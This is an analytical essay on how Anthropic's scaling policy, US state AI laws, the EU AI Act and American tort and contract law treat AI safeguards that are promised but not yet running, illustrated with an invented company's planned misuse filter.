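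| Ability of the model | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, running | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, even against well-funded teams |
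| Carrying out sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research, log and analyse its AI development, and improve its testing | A strong argument that covers state-backed users and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

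In the top row, Anthropic plans to maintain a deployed safeguard and also expects to meet the industry-wide standard. In lower rows, where the danger is greater, its own plan consists more of research and reporting. The demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, appear in the right-hand column. Williams and Freund point out that this level of security used to be among Anthropic's own future commitments and is now only a recommendation.

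A third category, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a published list of safety goals. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will publicly grade its own progress against them. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier merely because it has failed to meet them.

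The relation between these categories is less clear than the table suggests. For models that could automate research, Anthropic writes "we will" before a list of security projects and monitoring measures. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and its associated documents. Williams and Freund read the "we will" as a commitment to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. If they are right, the commitment depends on a document whose contents Anthropic expressly declines to guarantee.

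Anthropic has kept some release gates for models that cross its threshold for automating research, but they now depend on other companies. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Neither gate applies in the most likely situation, where some competitors are careful and others aren't, or nobody can tell. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its managers.

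Under a policy like this, the invented company would have to keep a filter running if the filter was one of its existing protections. If the filter was a new measure against a new danger, it would probably be a Roadmap goal. If the company then missed the July date, it would publicly admit the failure but could keep selling the model in the meantime.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. Kaplan made the same point more briefly when he spoke of rivals "blazing ahead". The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

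Anthropic gives other reasons that have more to do with the design of if-then commitments. One is that it was hard to tell whether the "if" condition had been met. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

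The required safeguards were also a problem. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Promising not to proceed without that security is, in effect, promising to stop. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected that option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

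Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added an argument about pressure inside the company. As Williams and Freund summarize it, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This could have misled the public about the danger. Ambiguous tests make the problem worse, because when the evidence is evenly balanced and one answer could make a company lose its next product, people can avoid that answer without lying, just by asking for one more study.

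This seems to me the most serious of the objections to strict promises, because it affects the information that everyone else relies on.

By its own account, though, Anthropic resisted this pressure at ASL-3. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Those safeguards were within the company's means, and the higher ones might not have been. Another remedy is to let someone without a product to sell decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic accepts something close to this in its current policy, where it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.

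### A broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but in their own names, largely agree. Many readers thought the pause commitment was binding despite the escape clause, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Other critics hold that the commitment really was stronger than the company now suggests. If the promise was always conditional, Anthropic gave a false impression before 2026, and if it was firm, Anthropic went back on it in 2026. On either view, people should have given the promise less than full credit.

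Anthropic's defenders can reply that it withdrew the promise openly, before the hardest part was due, and kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund started out rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think that once Anthropic could no longer meet the old requirements alone, it had three realistic options: pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. Invoking the escape clause would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option because they consider honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep.

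Williams and Freund's argument is strongest if the old promise had no effect, and they admit they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. But Anthropic's own evidence is that the promise helped produce the ASL-3 filters. A commitment with even a modest chance of being kept also discourages a company from releasing an unprotected model, and Williams and Freund accept that removing the promise makes such a release more likely. They add that an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that publishing a worrying report alongside a new product would not.

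They also suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. These proposals are sensible, and outsiders could check a staffing figure more easily than the quality of an unfinished safeguard.

### How Risk Reports treat a planned safeguard

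Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the rules for these reports come closer than anything else in its policy to directly addressing the July filter. Since July 2026, each report has had a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must list the safeguards it has "implemented as of the coverage date" for each model and discuss how effective they are. It must then assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it describes its future plans under a separate heading.

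An unbuilt filter therefore doesn't belong in the list of safeguards. The structure of the company's rules suggests that it shouldn't lower the estimate of remaining risk either, but the rule for that estimate refers only to "our mitigations" and doesn't repeat the coverage date. A careful reader would check that the estimate counts only the safeguards in place on that date.

The rules are looser for measures that Anthropic plans to "implement shortly", which it may describe alongside those already running. Afterwards it must either act in line with the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. "Shortly" is not defined, and the company can miss its date and still comply by disclosing that it did. For example, if a report published on 1 March describes a filter due in April and the filter doesn't arrive, a reader might believe for about five months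 that it was running, because the next report could come as late as 1 September. Anthropic also promises to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This should discourage it from quietly abandoning the filter, but it sets no deadline for getting the filter working.

A release gate would also block a release after a bad result, whereas a Risk Report lets Anthropic carry on once it has explained whether its models' benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case depends heavily on the comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report on a model that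 has crossed the research-automation threshold leaves out so much that the public can't judge the conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether the filter it described in March was running by the summer.

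## What statutes and codes say about planned and implemented measures

Whether the company breaks the law by missing its July date depends on where it operates and what it put in writing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they let the developer choose the safeguards. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk itself, but its regulator can close a case in exchange for a binding promise.

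### California's duty to follow a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company must have a framework if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in over $500 million the year before. The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Suppose the invented company is large enough to need a framework, and its model gives such help.

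SB 53 requires the company to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. Two of them are applying safeguards in response to its risk assessments, and reviewing whether those safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't define "adequate" or name any safeguard that a model must have. A company could probably satisfy it with a procedure that lets managers count a filter due in July as a safeguard when they decide whether to release a model in January.

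So SB 53 requires more than a document, because the company must do what it wrote, but the company decides how much to write. Suppose it releases the model in January and the filter never arrives:

| What the company wrote | Has it broken its framework? |
|---|---|
| "We will not release such a model until a filter is running" | Yes, from January |
| "A filter will be running by 1 July" | Not until July |
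| "We will consider a filter where appropriate" | No, if it considered one |
| Nothing in the framework, but a July date in a separate voluntary policy | Probably not |

SB 53 has no separate category for planned safeguards. The closest it comes is in the transparency report that a developer must publish before or when it releases a model. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the "other steps taken to fulfill" its framework. A company reporting in January couldn't properly list a filter due in July, because it wouldn't yet have taken that step. But it doesn't have to list the steps it hasn't taken, so a reader would have to compare the report with the framework to notice what was missing.

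Redactions can make it harder to compare planned and implemented measures. Developers may remove details from published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law gives nobody the power to block the release or order the company to install the filter. It also doesn't explain how to count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes what constitutes one as legally unclear. If a filter due on 1 July is still missing at the end of December, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if the whole delay counts as one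 violation, or $184 million if each of the 184 days counts separately. The text sets no daily rate, so a company would have good grounds to contest the daily count.

The attorney general also has to find out that the filter is missing. A July 2025 version of the bill would have helped. According to the California State Assembly, it required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

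It relies more on employees. If staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law, the company may not retaliate against them for reporting this to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. An engineer assigned to the filter would know whether it was running and could report that without waiting for an audit.

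### Honest mistakes and missed dates

SB 53 separately bans all developers of frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented their framework and are complying with it. The codified text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

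Both conditions matter for a promised safeguard. If the company announces in January that it will add a filter in July, and bases that date on its engineers' realistic schedule, it is probably exempt even if the work runs late. If the chief executive sincerely believes in the July date, but the engineers have already reported that nobody knows how to build the filter, the announcement may be honest but not reasonable. If a salesperson tells a customer in March that the filter is already screening requests, the plan to add it doesn't make that statement true.

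SB 53's good-faith exemption applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework. A company that puts the July date in its framework and misses it for honest reasons has still failed to comply, though the penalty may be lower because it depends on severity. If the company gave the date only at a press conference, its honesty would probably protect it.

This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep dates and firm wording out of the framework. Outsiders can check a precise promise, which makes it more useful to the public than a vague one but also exposes the company to more legal risk. SB 53 doesn't offset this incentive by setting a minimum level of precision.

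Smaller frontier developers face even less risk. The ban on misleading statements applies to them, but the penalty provision names only large developers.

### Changing the promise

A company that realises in June that the filter will be late can also change its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company doesn't need anyone's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

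Suppose the company adopts an amendment on 20 June that moves the date from 1 July to 1 December. It has until 20 July to publish the amendment, so for most of July the public could be relying on a date the company has abandoned. The text doesn't make clear whether, by 1 July, the unpublished amendment has already replaced the old promise. If the company waits until 10 July to amend, its position is worse, because it has missed a date that was still in force.

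Even so, the rule improves on purely voluntary frameworks. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions left out many of the material changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify each material change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is roughly right for commitments in the legal framework, though the company can still abandon them publicly.

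### Anthropic's two frameworks

A developer can separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones, as Anthropic has done. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of existing good practice and wrote that covered models would be "legally held to this standard". In December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

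At that point the voluntary policy still committed Anthropic to pause if safeguards were not ready. Two months later Anthropic dropped that commitment from the policy, which it had kept separate from the framework it used for legal compliance. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. On that reading, Anthropic complied with SB 53 partly by promising less in the document that the state could enforce.

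Anthropic says it has two documents partly because it wants the voluntary policy to describe the best practices it believes in, even where they go beyond the law or differ from it. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep that policy focused on its most central measures rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. The voluntary policy gives the term its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats, while SB 53 sets numerical thresholds that a much smaller disaster could reach.

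These reasons are plausible. The compliance framework also covers more dangers than the voluntary policy, though it could still promise less about each one. According to Anthropic's summary from July 2026, the framework covers hacking, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. None of these has its own threshold in the current voluntary policy, and Williams and Freund note that the February revision removed radiological and nuclear risks.

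Keeping voluntary policies outside the law may also have a practical benefit. If every promise became legally binding as soon as a company published it, companies might publish fewer ambitious goals that they aren't sure they can meet. But a promise that isn't legally binding is also easier to drop, so outsiders should give it less credit.

The separation between Anthropic's SB 53 framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy may not hold. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could also describe the policy, and Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". An attorney general could therefore argue that the company must comply with both documents, and Anthropic could reply that it published only one of them to meet the law. The definition doesn't clearly support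 either argument. Either way, the ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to be following the voluntary policy.

People disagree about whether SB 53 should have set minimum safeguards. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) disagrees, quoting the expert report that California commissioned before the law: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of the evidence.

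Ball's point is a good reason not to write one filter design into a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies avoid saying what result a safeguard must achieve and by when, since they can state both without fixing the design. The first months under SB 53 suggest that publication alone doesn't solve this problem. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

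### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York came closer to requiring the safeguards themselves. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards before deploying a model and barred them from deploying one if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that text, the company would have had to defend its January release on the basis of the safeguards in place at the time.

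An amendment has since replaced that text with one that closely follows California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois penalties below come from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology vendor.

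| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. The difference could matter. A company that writes "we will consider a filter where appropriate" might do what that sentence says and still violate New York law because the sentence is too vague.

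New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. The office can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could use these powers, without a new statute, to ask developers which safeguards are running and which are only planned, but the law doesn't require it to do so.

New York's amended act requires a developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must be up to date and identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to include any information about safeguards, and the act doesn't make permission to operate depend on having a working safeguard, such as a filter. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

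Illinois's main addition is the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an official version from before final passage (the engrossed text), requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

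Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". This matters for the second company in the earlier table, which wrote that a filter would be running by 1 July. If the filter was missing, its auditor would have to report a material deviation, with an explanation and recommendations. Much less changes for the company that promised only to consider a filter. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, but the main test is whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which still let the company choose its safeguards.

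Timing also limits what the audit can achieve in the near future. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. If a developer promises a safeguard for the summer of 2027, the deadline will pass before Illinois requires an audit.

Developers are unlikely to escape these laws by moving, because they offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This helps explain why state law has so far made companies' promises enforceable without specifying what they must promise.

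### The European rule on acceptable risk

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", broadly meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU, and to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. On its face, the duty to mitigate a risk isn't satisfied by publishing a plan to mitigate it later.

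Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter was published in July 2025. The Code gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator sees more than the public does.

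The Code requires each signatory's framework to describe, at a high level, the signatory's "implemented and planned" processes and measures. The signatory must also define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach a new one. The Code therefore gives planning a legitimate role before a model becomes dangerous.

The decision to go ahead follows a different rule. A signatory may continue developing a model, release it or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. These can include withholding or restricting the model. The signatory must also put safeguards in place and then reassess the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on this chapter of the Code,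 follows the same sequence.

For the January release, the company should list the filter in its framework as a planned measure but shouldn't count it when judging whether the unfiltered model is acceptable. If the risk is too high without the filter, the company has to wait for the filter or find another protection that works now. The Code applies the same rule to development and internal use, so the company can't avoid it by keeping the model off the market.

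The main weakness of the rule is that the company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could set them so loosely that the unfiltered model passes. The Code limits this by requiring the company to justify its criteria and leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as underestimating the model's abilities or overestimating a safeguard that attackers learn to get around. The company must also send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. A company that relied on its model being too weak to be dangerous would therefore have to say at what point that argument would no longer hold.

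The Code treats security against theft somewhat differently, letting signatories phase in the required measures as their models become more capable. That is sensible for an early model that would be of little use to a thief. But because the phase-in depends on the model's capabilities, a company whose security team has fallen behind gets no extra time.

### How a commitment becomes binding under Article 93

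The AI Act has one procedure, in Article 93, by which a promise can end a case. The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. If it became worried about the invented model, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The Commission requests information from the company and, if necessary, evaluates the model. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by warning of a systemic risk.
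2. The evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concern about the risk. It can now request that the company implement safeguards. It can also request that the company restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
3. Before making such a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company.
4. During the dialogue, the company offers a commitment, for example to have the filter running by July.
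5. The Commission may issue a decision that makes the commitment binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

The last step comes closer than anything in the American state laws to giving a promised safeguard the same legal credit as a working one. The case can end in March even though the filter won't block anything until July. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to wait for the filter, test it or limit the model in the meantime.

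The procedure can still be useful. A company that knows its systems may propose a better safeguard than the regulator would, and a negotiated decision could take effect sooner than a disputed one. The company also can no longer drop the promise by editing a web page. The Commission doesn't have to accept what the company offers, and could insist on a fixed deadline, an outside test and a restriction on biological questions until the filter passes. Those terms would protect people from March, whereas closing the case without them would leave the danger in place until July.

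A provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, that is up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission must also take account of commitments under Article 93 or a code of practice when it sets a fine, so promises can affect the fine as well as the decision to close the case.

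The Act should be more explicit about what happens when a provider breaks a binding commitment. Article 101, which covers fines, refers to a provider that fails to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93". Because the provider offered the commitment, its lawyers might argue that the Commission never requested it. The Commission could answer that breaking the commitment infringes the Act more generally, or shows that the provider failed to mitigate systemic risk.

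EU competition law has a similar procedure but avoids this doubt. If a company breaks a binding commitment, the law expressly lets the Commission fine it and reopen the case. Article 93 has no equivalent provision on reopening, so a careful decision would state what happens if the filter is late.

### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or to have particular safeguards running before they release a model. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirements for frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards to replace the state laws. Anthropic's federal proposal, made in 2025 and restated that December, was closer to SB 53. It would require companies to publish frameworks and make it illegal to lie about complying with them, without locking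 in specific technical approaches.

Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

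The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Whether a planned filter would count toward approval depends on the conditions the regulator applies. The company would have to finish the filter first if the regulator must judge the model as it stands, but a promise could be enough if the regulator may approve a release on condition that the company adds safeguards later.

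The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A missing filter wouldn't automatically breach a federal standard, but it could matter when the government decides whether a model is dangerous enough to block. The company would then be less certain in advance which safeguards it needs, and the regulator would have more discretion over whether to give credit for planned ones.

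The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check for themselves whether a filter was running rather than rely on the company's announcement. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could give safeguards time to catch up. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the draft became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

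## When an unbuilt or abandoned safeguard creates liability for harm

The state laws let an attorney general seek penalties, but that money doesn't go to people injured with the model's help. If a user gets help from the unfiltered model in April and people fall ill, the victims would have to rely on much older law, most of it made by judges. Their main claim would be negligence, which requires proving that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused their injuries.

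How well the promised filter would have worked affects whether its absence counts as a cause of the harm. Victims usually have to show that they would probably have escaped harm if the company had taken proper care. If the filter would have stopped nine attempts in ten, a jury could conclude that it would have stopped this one, unless the attacker was unusually skilled. If the company had promised only a keyword filter that stops four in ten, the attack would probably have succeeded anyway, and the victims could lose.

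Duty is often harder to prove, because people generally don't have to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Colin Doyle, a law professor quoted in LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, said that the legal system "disfavors" making a company responsible for the independent actions of others. The victims can reply that the company didn't just fail to protect them, because it also released the model. If a court accepts that argument, the company owed them ordinary care whether or not it had promised a filter. Otherwise, the promise itself might create a duty.

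### When a volunteer takes on a duty

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. American courts often take this rule from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's non-binding summaries of case law. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, a service they should recognise as necessary to protect another person. As a Kansas court stated the rule in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, such a person is liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk of harm or if the harm resulted from the other person's reliance on the service.

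Section 324A, which the Minnesota case *Bjerke v. Johnson* quotes, extends the rule to third parties. California has adopted it, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. The victims in the invented case would need to show that the company undertook to provide a service to someone else, such as a customer, and should have known that outsiders' safety depended on it. They would also have to show that the company was careless and that this led to their injuries. Finally, they would need one of three further facts:

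- the carelessness increased the risk;
- the company had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the victims;
- the customer or the victims relied on the company.

People poisoned in April have probably never heard of the July filter, so they can't say they relied on it. The company's failure to build it also didn't make the model more dangerous than it would have been with no promise. Section 42 of the Restatement (Third), the modern version of section 323, explicitly compares the risk with what it would have been without the undertaking.

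The victims' best chance of holding the AI company liable may be to show that someone else relied on its promise. Suppose a school district uses the model and pays another firm to screen its students' requests. In February the AI company assures the district in writing that its own filter will be running by July, so the district lets the screening contract lapse in June. The filter never arrives, and in September a student uses the model to poison a classmate. Under section 324A, the district's reliance on the assurance can support the classmate's claim, even though the classmate did not rely on it.

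In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals also held that the duty extends only as far as the undertaking, that the harm must be physical, and that the undertaking can't serve only the volunteer's own purposes. A promise to filter questions about pathogens therefore wouldn't create a duty to filter questions about explosives. A company could also argue that it built a filter only to protect its reputation, but that would be hard to maintain if it had advertised the filter as protecting the public.

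### Whether a promise alone is enough

Section 323 expressly leaves open whether someone who promises to help but never begins has undertaken anything. Courts have since disagreed.

In *Light v. NIPSCO Industries, Inc.*, a 2001 Indiana case, a gas utility had allegedly assured a customer that it would inspect the connections to his appliances and "make them do it right". There was no evidence that it tried. The majority held that a promise can be enough if the injured person relied on it. A separate opinion pointed out that the Restatement had declined to adopt that rule.

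Ten years later, the Illinois Supreme Court reached the opposite result on different facts in *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011). Two parents had told their son that no alcohol would be allowed at a party in their home. Guests allegedly drank anyway, and the estate of a teenager who died sued the parents. The court found no voluntary undertaking, because the parents had stated an intention but done nothing to carry it out.

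The two decisions are easier to reconcile if liability depends on reliance. Light heard the utility's assurance himself and could have arranged another inspection, while the parents in Illinois had mainly given an instruction to their own son. The drafters of section 42 were also more willing to treat a promise as an undertaking when somebody relies on it. Most people injured through an AI model could not show reliance, because a company usually publishes its safety framework to the general public and few of those injured will have read it.

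### The watchman at the crossing

Abandoning a safeguard that people have come to expect can be legally worse than never providing it. The classic example is the Sixth Circuit's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930). The railroad had long kept a watchman at a road crossing, although no statute required one. Stewart, who knew about the watchman, was riding in a truck when a train hit it. The watchman, who was in or just outside his hut, gave no warning.

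In *Erie R.R. v. Stewart*, the trial judge instructed the jury that the watchman's absence from the crossing was negligence as a matter of law. The railroad appealed over this instruction and lost. According to Casebriefs' summary of the case, someone who voluntarily takes a precaution and then removes it without due notice is negligent and liable to an injured party. A traveller who would look for trains at an ordinary crossing may assume the road is clear if a watchman who always steps out is absent.

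So the rival company that switched on a filter in January without promising anything could still be liable if it quietly removes the filter after customers have stopped screening requests themselves because they know it is there. The table applies the undertaking rule to the school district.

| What the AI company does | What the school district does | Strength of an undertaking claim |
|---|---|---|
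| Promises a filter and builds nothing | Keeps its own screening | Weak |
| Promises a filter and builds nothing | Drops its own screening because of the promise | Stronger, but depends on the state |
| Runs a filter, then quietly turns it off | Had dropped its own screening because of the filter | Strong |
| Runs a filter, then gives the district time to replace it before turning it off | Does nothing | Weak |

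The rule may give companies some reason not to build safeguards, since a company that never builds one has nothing to withdraw. This incentive is limited because a company can avoid much of the extra liability by giving proper notice, and one that never builds a safeguard may still be liable for carelessly releasing a dangerous model.

### A plan as evidence

Even when a promise creates no legal duty, victims can use it as evidence that the company breached a duty it already had. If the company wrote before the harm occurred that its model needed a filter against biological misuse, it can hardly argue in court that nobody foresaw the danger. The promise also suggests that the company thought it could build the filter.

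A promise to add a filter in July doesn't prove that the company could have had it ready in January. If the July date was realistic, it may help the company by showing that the work needed six more months. The victims would then argue that the company could have delayed the launch. Judges sometimes weigh such choices with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

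Suppose that running the model without a filter from January to July carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, and a filter that stops nine attacks in ten would prevent $45 million of it. Under the formula, the January release is careless if waiting until July would cost $30 million in lost sales and other benefits, but not if it would cost $100 million. Juries don't have to reason this way, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the victims' lawyers could use the company's own risk assessment as a starting point.

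The company can also use its plan as evidence that it took the danger seriously. American courts often let jurors see a company's internal safety rules but generally don't treat a breach of them as negligence in itself. One reason is that doing so would encourage companies to write less demanding rules.

### Repairs made after the harm

If the filter goes live in July, three months after the poisonings, the victims will want to tell the jury that the company fixed the problem as soon as people got hurt. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents this in federal court. Plaintiffs may not use a measure taken after the harm to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company facing a lawsuit might delay a repair for fear that jurors would see it as an admission of fault.

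The rule has exceptions. If the company claims that no workable filter was possible, the victims may use the July filter to show that one was. They may also use it to challenge a witness's credibility. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it wouldn't keep out the plan published in January. A company therefore gets more protection for a repair it makes after an injury than for a plan it wrote before one, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep plans vague.

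Rule 407 refers to measures that someone has "taken". If the company responds to the poisonings only by promising a filter, a judge would have to decide whether a promise counts. The rule's purpose suggests it should, because a company may keep quiet about planned fixes if it fears its announcement will become evidence. But excluding the announcement would protect a company that never built the filter.

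### Why contract law rarely helps

A customer who pays a company to deliver a filter by July can sue for breach of contract if it doesn't arrive by then. Members of the public usually have no contract claim when a company breaks a pledge it made to them, because a contract normally requires a bargain and they gave the company nothing in return.

Promissory estoppel can fill that gap. A court may enforce a promise even without a bargain if the company should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The school district has a plausible claim. If it dropped a screening service because of the company's written assurance and then had to pay $200,000 for a replacement, a court could award it that amount. Someone who merely felt reassured by a press release would have a much weaker claim.

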